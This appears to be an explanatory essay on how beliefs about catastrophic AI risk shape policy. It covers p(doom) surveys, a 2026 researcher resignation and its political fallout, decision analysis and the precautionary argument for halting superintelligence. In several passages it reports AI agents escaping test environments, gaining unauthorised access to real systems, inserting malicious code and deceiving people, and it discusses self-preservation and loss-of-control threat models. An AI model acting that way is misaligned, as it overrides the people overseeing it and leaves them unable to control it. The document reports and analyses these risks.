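# How beliefs about catastrophic AI risk shape government, company and activist strategy

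## What people believe about catastrophic AI risk and how belief can change strategy

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of civilisation, such as mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Governments, companies and campaigners have all cited these risks to justify different decisions. Some want to stop AI development, others want safety rules, and others want to build the technology faster than their rivals.

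Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable AI models of their time, are the closest to building it. They include the American firms Anthropic and OpenAI. A common fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Researchers often express their worry as a single figure called p(doom), which *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes as shorthand for the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe. People often state a p(doom) without giving a date or saying exactly what would count as doom.

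### The week of 7 to 11 September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

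Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger kept his job. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, then told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

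Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill he and Representative Greg Casar proposed would impose prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Other American lawmakers also called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. In Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she saw a real need for global AI rules. Her reasoning, according to Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026), was that the European Union already requires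 companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their advanced models, but no comparable duty applies worldwide.

On 10 September, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was worried instead that the United States would end up "in a very bad position" if it did not win at AI. He put the American lead over China at about a year.

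The gap widened over the next two weeks. Trump called the fear of imminent extinction a "hoax" and attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to slow down (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). By 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries had joined the Commission in asking for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

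### Five parts of a belief about catastrophe

Both sides of that week's quarrel were worried, but Trump was worried about something different. A belief about catastrophe has at least five parts, and two people who agree on most of them can still want opposite things.

The most important part of a belief about catastrophic AI risk is what the danger is. Coxon and Hubinger fear loss of control. Other people fear misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a capable system for mass killing or repression. Trump fears a rival's victory. Some people fear stagnation, in which caution leaves diseases uncured and economies stuck when AI could have helped. Each of these can reasonably be called a catastrophe, but a policy against one may do nothing about another or make it worse.

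The likelihood of catastrophe gets the headlines, but it is the least well-supported part of these beliefs. In a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that risk analysts normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability. They argue that this method works poorly here because nobody can prove or disprove the futures in question. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and he presented it as one. Coxon gave no figure. He claimed that AI *could* kill everyone, which is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%.

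The best strategy depends on how soon people expect the danger. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would be a sensible response to a danger in the 2040s but would come too late for one in 2029. Forecasts with similar wording can cover very different periods. In September 2026, "by the end of the decade" meant a little over four years, while "within the next decade" meant ten. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. This is only an illustration, since few people who worry about AI think the danger is constant.

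People who fear an AI catastrophe will back a policy to prevent it only if they think at least one response would work. Scribner sorts the proposed responses into slowing development, regulating it, and restricting what AI systems can access and do. Slowing down runs into the prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would all gain by holding back together but any that held back alone would lose. Coxon thought that recent "warning shots", such as an attack on the AI company Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models, had made agreements between American developers more feasible. He was less hopeful about a global race, and said that stopping one might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

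Finally, people disagree about who can prevent a catastrophe. Coxon disagreed with his employer, Anthropic, on this. He said people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought no private company should take such a gamble. Virkkunen looks to international rules. Trump, according to Geo News' summary, thinks the only guardrails needed are a smart president and the United States itself.

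According to Stanciuc, Coxon decided that the argument from competition was not a good enough reason to keep working, while Hubinger decided that it was. That seems right about Coxon, who spelled out his reasons. It is partly a guess about Hubinger, who agreed with the warning in his reply and defended Anthropic's effort but did not explain why he stayed.

### Two officials who both say 10%

A p(doom) alone does little to determine which strategy someone favors. As a hypothetical example, suppose two officials in the same government both think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years if their country carries on as it is, and they agree on how bad it would be.

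The first official fears loss of control. She believes only her own country is close to building a system that could escape, so she thinks a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. She thinks a crash programme would leave less time for safety work and raise the chance to 20%. The second official fears that a hostile state will reach decisive AI first. He thinks a halt at home would give that state the lead and raise the chance to 30%, while a crash programme would cut it to 3%.

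| Course of action | First official: loss of control | Second official: a rival's victory | A colleague with both fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Halt at home | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Crash programme | 20% | 3% | 23% |

She wants the halt and he wants the crash programme. Asked for their p(doom), they would give the same answer.

The reason is that a p(doom) usually describes one course of action, often unspecified, while a decision depends on the difference between courses. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *p(a)* the chance of catastrophe under course *a*, and *C(a)* the other losses from that course. A decision-maker who minimises expected loss picks the course with the smallest *p(a)L + C(a)*. For the first official, moving from the present course to a halt is worth up to 0.08*L*. For the second, the same move has negative value even before economic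 costs.

The right-hand column adds the two dangers together, assuming they cannot both happen. This colleague is twice as worried as either official, yet her best option is to change nothing. She would prefer a halt that also bound the rival. If that brought the risk of loss of control to 2% and the risk of a rival's victory to 5%, her total would fall to 7%. Whether she pushes for it depends on whether she thinks the rival would agree and comply.

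The first official's view could easily change too. Suppose she learns that the rival is only months behind. A halt at home might then cut the chance of losing control only from 10% to 9%, since someone else would build the system anyway. If she also believes that her own country's developers are more careful, building faster could look like the safer choice. She would then share the reasoning that Coxon attributes to Anthropic, without having changed her mind about the danger or its likelihood.

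### The main camps

Most people who argue about AI strategy belong to one of a few camps, though many belong to two. Supporters of a halt, such as Sanders, want governments to stop development before anyone loses control of it. Regulators, such as Virkkunen, would let development continue if developers assess the dangers and follow public rules. Safety-minded developers, such as Anthropic, think powerful AI is coming regardless, so careful people should lead its development. National competitors see a rival's lead as the disaster, which is why Trump was still calling AI a critical race against China on 15 September (Feng and Martínez, 2026, *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears*). Accelerationists want AI to go faster because they think its benefits, or the harms of delay, outweigh the dangers.

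Another camp rejects the terms of the debate and puts present harms first: the market power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. These critics say that talk of uncontrollable AI draws money and regulators' attention away from such problems. Some regard it as a political manoeuvre, and others suspect marketing, a charge Coxon denied in advance. Bareis and colleagues, who are sympathetic to these critics, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in institutions, infrastructure or corporate power.

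The review is a fair warning about the academic literature, but its search for papers was done in September 2024. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents make it harder to call loss of control purely speculative, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

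### Telling influence from justification

Holding a belief is one thing and acting because of it is another. A minister who has long wanted to subsidise domestic chip factories can discover the Chinese threat afterwards and sincerely believe in it. Four conditions, taken together, make a reasonable case that a belief shaped a decision:

1. The belief came before the decision.
2. There is a traceable route from one to the other, such as a letter, an adviser or a meeting.
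3. The decision cost the actor something, whether money, votes, time or position.
4. The actor's interests alone would not have produced the same decision.

Coxon's resignation does well on all four. He explained his reasons, gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. But the evidence for his motives comes from Coxon himself, which is a weakness.

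Sanders is a mixed case because Coxon's post can explain the timing of his briefing for senators but not his support for a pause in AI development. The day after the resignation, he wrote to fellow senators, pointed to the post and invited them to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton and other experts. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, saw the letter, which documents the link between the warning and the briefing. However, organising a briefing takes little effort, and Curi describes Sanders as already "the lawmaker behind legislation that would pause AI development".

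The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes further and credits Coxon's letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. The order of events fits that claim, but it is hard to tell how much the letter itself contributed. The article says the resignation "reignited" a push, which implies that the push had begun earlier, and the summer's break-outs had already alarmed Washington.

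The governments' positions also predate the week, so neither depended on Coxon. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reported on 6 September that Virkkunen had told a summit the United States was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, while Washington argued otherwise at the same event. An older belief about catastrophe may still have shaped either position, but checking this would require evidence from years earlier. In Trump's case, the difficulty lies with the third and fourth conditions, because fear of losing to China supports policies that the American AI industry would mostly want anyway. His words therefore cannot show whether the fear influences his policy, though this is not evidence that he is insincere.

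Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. OpenAI gives up nothing by considering a slowdown, but if it slowed while its competitors did not, the third condition would be met and the fourth probably would be too.

People can also overstate or understate how dangerous they believe AI is. Sceptics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon, however, claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private.

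Much writing on the subject uses a looser test than this one. Bareis and colleagues say that the idea of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. One of their examples is von der Leyen's 2023 speech to the European Parliament, in which she repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The speech shows that she knew of the warning, but showing that it changed European policy would require finding a rule that the Commission would not otherwise have written. Bareis and colleagues also cite Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, as a striking case of such thinking combining with political power. Trump's answer in September 2026 weakens that example, because he said he did not share Musk's belief despite having worked closely with him.

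## How much risk experts, officials and the public perceive

Judging whether a belief changed a policy requires knowing what people believed. Researchers have often measured the beliefs of AI scientists and the general public, but seldom those of people in government, which matter most for policy.

### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They also asked about the qualities of each hazard, such as how new it was and how much control people had over it. Slovic summarised this research, known as the psychometric study of risk, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The ratings were best explained by dread, meaning that a hazard feels uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity, meaning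 that it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood.

Risk experts' ratings followed annual deaths closely, but expected deaths explained laypeople's ratings much less well. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The laypeople thought nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they feared what it might do in an unusually bad year.

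Psychometric research has found that people tend to fear a risk more when it is dreaded and unfamiliar. AI would probably score high on both, so the public would be likely to fear it a lot whether the chance of catastrophe were 20% or 0.02%. Public fear is therefore weak evidence of how likely catastrophe is, though that doesn't make the fear foolish. Experts on loss of control can't check their judgement against a record of past harm, as experts on car accidents can with the death toll.

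People also respond weakly to the size of a harm, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who thought about AI this way would want roughly the same safety rules for a system that might kill 8,000 people as for one that might kill 8 billion. This is a problem for campaigners who put existential risk ahead of other AI harms, because much of their case rests on the size of the harm.

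The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Such a story can make similar deaths seem more common than they are. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction and rose only when the press covered AI-related suicides in late August 2025. The habit should make people underrate unprecedented dangers such as extinction, because they have no examples to recall. It can also inflate a fear temporarily, so polls from the weeks after Coxon's resignation may overstate lasting concern.

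### What AI researchers and forecasters think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of AI researchers. It covered 2,778 people in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

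The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues disagreed about how fast AI should progress. The typical respondent saw a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, but when asked which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% chose a slower one. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so the sample may over-represent researchers with strong views in either direction.

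From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether debate would bring 169 people's risk estimates closer together. Some were specialists in fields relevant to long-term risks, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting near-term events. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Structured debate produced almost no convergence on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with a median of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

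The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 short-range forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, and superforecasters had given 9.3%.

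The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI progress weaken a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, which was that superforecasters have the better record. Those forecasts don't show that the specialists are also closer to the truth about extinction, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about whether people will keep control of it.

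In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, asking mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. Other respondents saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

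The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because those help with almost any goal. Field infers that better explanations of such concepts would help. They might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and we can't tell from a survey like this whether the worry or the knowledge came first. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, so their averages are based on ten people or fewer.

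77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that others overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the sample must have held both opinions, which are compatible because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

### How one survey produces several headline numbers

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked their respondents differently worded questions about extreme outcomes, so their results show how much a headline number depends on the wording.

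| What the respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI, no date given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

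A newspaper could accurately report from this survey that AI researchers see a 5% risk or a 19% risk. It could also report that about half of them put the risk at 10% or more, based on one of the question's wordings.

The median estimate of extinction risk was twice as high when the question named loss of control as the cause, even though extinction from that one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each respondent saw only one of the three extinction questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Perhaps naming a mechanism made extinction easier for the experts to picture and therefore seem more likely, an effect known as the availability heuristic.

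Setting a limit of 100 years made surprisingly little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers expected any such disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the date. The time frame still matters when comparing this figure with other estimates. If the danger were spread evenly, 5% over 100 years would be about 0.5% over the next decade, roughly a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate for the same period.

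The gap between median and mean comes from a minority with very high estimates. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, close to the real survey's figures. If the most worried researcher then lowered her answer from 80% to 20%, the mean would drop to about 10% and the median would not change. The median describes what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better for calculating an expected loss, if every researcher's opinion gets equal weight, because it accounts for the chance that the pessimists are right.

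The form of the answer can affect people's estimates even more than the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when respondents first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their 5% is still not a precise estimate.

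Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before the talks at a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a lightly adapted version of the extinction question that had no time limit. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event on AI extinction are not typical. It also mentions the changed wording and AI progress since 2023.

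Policymakers can learn from these surveys that serious worry is common among people who build AI and that it predates the events of 2026. The surveys can also track changes in opinion when the question stays the same. For example, the mean answer to the undated question barely moved, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. But a p(doom) is not measured the way an engine's failure rate is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating one, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

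The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes may make it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise. Better definitions would also help. In the panel's ninth wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. People could at least agree afterwards on whether that had happened. But a single figure, like the two officials' 10%, doesn't determine which course governments take.

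### What the public fears

Pollsters usually ask the public to rate risks in words such as "somewhat likely", while researchers ask experts for percentages, so the results are hard to compare. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults on the chance of AI destroying humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought this was somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Among people who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

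Polls multiplied after the warnings of September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on a survey for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds in the same survey warned of a "moderate risk", which sounds much calmer. Neither phrase translates into a probability, because one respondent may call a 2% chance of extinction moderate and another may call it enormous.

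At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This was 20 points higher than the YouGov figure, but that does not necessarily mean fear had risen by that much, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most people with fire insurance are.

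The evidence on whether opinion shifted in September is mixed. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, suggests that opinion did shift. The warnings may have changed people's views of AI's future more than their views of its everyday effects.

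Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, a question that most polls leave out. Of the respondents, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, which reflects the fear of losing control behind the September warnings. Even so, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

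The public was more united on the remedy than researchers were in 2023. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 47% favoured slowing down and 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. About 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. However, these respondents did not have to weigh the delay against a Chinese lead or a lost job.

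YouGov found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. A Republican president therefore has less reason to fear his own voters over AI, even when national majorities are large.

Outside the United States, both worry and enthusiasm about AI have grown. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025, found more people concerned than excited about the technology's use. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its annual AI Index, found that anxiety was rising, but that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products also rose, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

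### Being worried and ranking AI high

Salience is how highly people rank an issue compared with other issues. Concern is how worried they say they are about it when asked. A voter can be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that wants more public pressure for AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, write that around 60% of respondents in polls, including this one, are concerned about losing control of AI. But when respondents compared AI with other problems, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

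Every month, Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name, without prompting, the most important problem facing the country. From January to July 2026, no more than 1% in any month gave an answer in its category for the advancement of computers and technology. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 American adults on 8 to 12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote in the congressional elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). More named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest.

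AI's salience almost certainly rose less than the apparent jump from 1% to 35% in three months. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI themselves and usually mention only one or two problems, while AP-NORC's could name several important issues. A June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First suggests that how the question is asked matters a great deal. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, as GZERO Media (2026) reported. That same month, Gallup's category registered less than 1% in the United States.

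The time frame probably matters too. Gallup asks about problems "today", so someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 2030 could still name inflation. The 35% figure also doesn't measure fear of extinction. EconoTimes reports a separate Gallup finding that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, and for many people AI as an election issue may mean noise from data centres and higher electricity bills.

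Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions shape the outcome more than public demand does. If so, a 73% majority that is concerned but has other priorities leaves officials fairly free to follow their own beliefs.

### What officials believe

Those beliefs are hard to establish. The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute's report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), found that a majority considered the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The think tank published the results on 2 September 2026, six days before Coxon resigned, so respondents were not reacting to his resignation.

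This question ties the danger to a course of action, which most questions about p(doom) don't do. The answers show that people whose careers centred on national rivalry can doubt whether the race is worth the risk. However, "at or above" combines people who find the risk barely acceptable with people who find it unacceptable. The sample is small, and the respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who no longer have to defend a government's policy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

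Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years. In it, Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the institute said they were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. She described only "a sizable minority" as fearing that AI would slip out of human hands with very harmful consequences. Respondents may have taken "outside human control" to mean ordinary autonomy, such as a drone choosing its own route. Otherwise, many of them expected humans to lose control of AI without expecting a disaster.

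Evidence on elected politicians is weaker. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* drew on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 American states, under 2% of the country's total, but its subject was how AI policy becomes partisan, not how much risk legislators perceive. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score public statements by every member of Congress. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had did not divide along ideological lines. The author warned that the scores were noisy. The models used date from 2024 and 2025, so the scoring was probably done well before Congress's alarm in September 2026.

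Public statements are an unreliable guide to what officials believe. A senator may privately fear losing control of AI but say nothing because voters care more about prices, or may talk about extinction because a viral post has drawn attention to it. An anonymous survey of sitting legislators, with a fixed definition of catastrophe and separate risk estimates for a pause in AI development and for a race, would avoid much of this problem.

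## The precautionary case for halting or prohibiting advanced AI

An official who cannot tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.4% or 10% still has to decide what to allow. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such decisions. These rules allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

### Weak, strong and catastrophic versions

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. This version permits action and leaves room to weigh the cost, and few people object to it, partly because it requires so little.

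A strong version of the precautionary principle requires action and shifts the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, places that burden on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. A strong rule would bar a company from training an AI system until it had shown that the system would be safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution, because precautions carry risks too. Banning a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended a narrower rule, under which regulators should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot give it a reliable probability.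 They should still consider what the measures cost and any new dangers they create.

A stricter rule, maximin, requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to limit the rule to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also required that the feared outcomes be realistic.

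AI plausibly meets the first of these conditions, because survey estimates of extinction risk vary so much with how the question is worded. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since a cancer patient may care a great deal about how AI could improve on present medicine.

Maximin also gives no basis for choosing between options that have the same worst outcome. Extinction could follow from racing ahead, from halting at home while a rival builds the same system, or from a global treaty that somebody secretly breaks. A supporter of the treaty can dismiss its failure as unrealistic, but that is a judgement about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

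### The argument for prohibition

A detailed recent case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that could postpone superintelligence for decades. The general argument runs like this:

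1. Losing control of superintelligence would do irreversible harm.
2. The probability of that harm is not negligible.
3. Nobody knows an adequate method of control.
4. Waiting would cost less than the harm.
5. Developers must therefore prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains how irreversible harm differs from other harm in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He writes society's welfare as *W* = E∫*e*^(−*ρt*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*, the expected sum over time of the satisfaction *u* that people get from consumption *c*, discounted at the rate *ρ*. The term *S* equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or depression lowers *c* for some years, but extinction sets *S* to 0 permanently.

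Most of the harms that people fear from AI are not irreversible. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive AI-driven cyberattacks, wars and economic upheaval, but not recover from permanent disempowerment by AI. The argument needs only one irreversible outcome, but premise 2 must then hold for that specific outcome, so a high probability of some kind of AI disaster is not enough.

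In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks premise 2. He grants that power would help an AI system reach many goals, but argues this doesn't mean the system would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

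That test shows how a model answers a question, but the worry is about how AI agents behave while pursuing a task. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen pointed out that in the summer of 2026, agents escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. None of them tried to take over the world, so the gap Thorstad found in the argument remains.

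However, a gap in an argument for danger is not evidence of safety. Thorstad says that a strong claim about catastrophe needs a strong argument, while supporters of precaution put that burden on the claim that superintelligence would be safe. But they can't defend premise 2 just by saying that nobody has proved safety, because that assumes the burden of proof they are trying to establish in premise 5. They need independent grounds, such as the median estimate of 5% among AI researchers in 2023, and those grounds are uncertain.

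### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the harm is big enough, almost any probability can seem to justify a ban. Leigh cites an estimate that future people could outnumber past ones by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Taken literally, the estimate implies that cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth about 100 billion lives. By this reasoning, anyone with a sufficiently frightening scenario could claim the whole public budget, and someone with an opposite scenario could make the same claim.

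The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this worry in his 2009 "dismal theorem." When extreme outcomes are not rare enough, expected losses can grow without limit, and the estimate depends on the part of the distribution researchers know least about. Sunstein's rule has the same problem unless regulators set a minimum level of plausibility.

Supporters of a halt can reply that their case doesn't rest on tiny probabilities. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, and say that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reply for anyone who believes the 10% estimate, but a weaker one for someone who starts from a one-in-a-million chance and relies on the number of future people to justify a halt.

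### Control, cures and rivals

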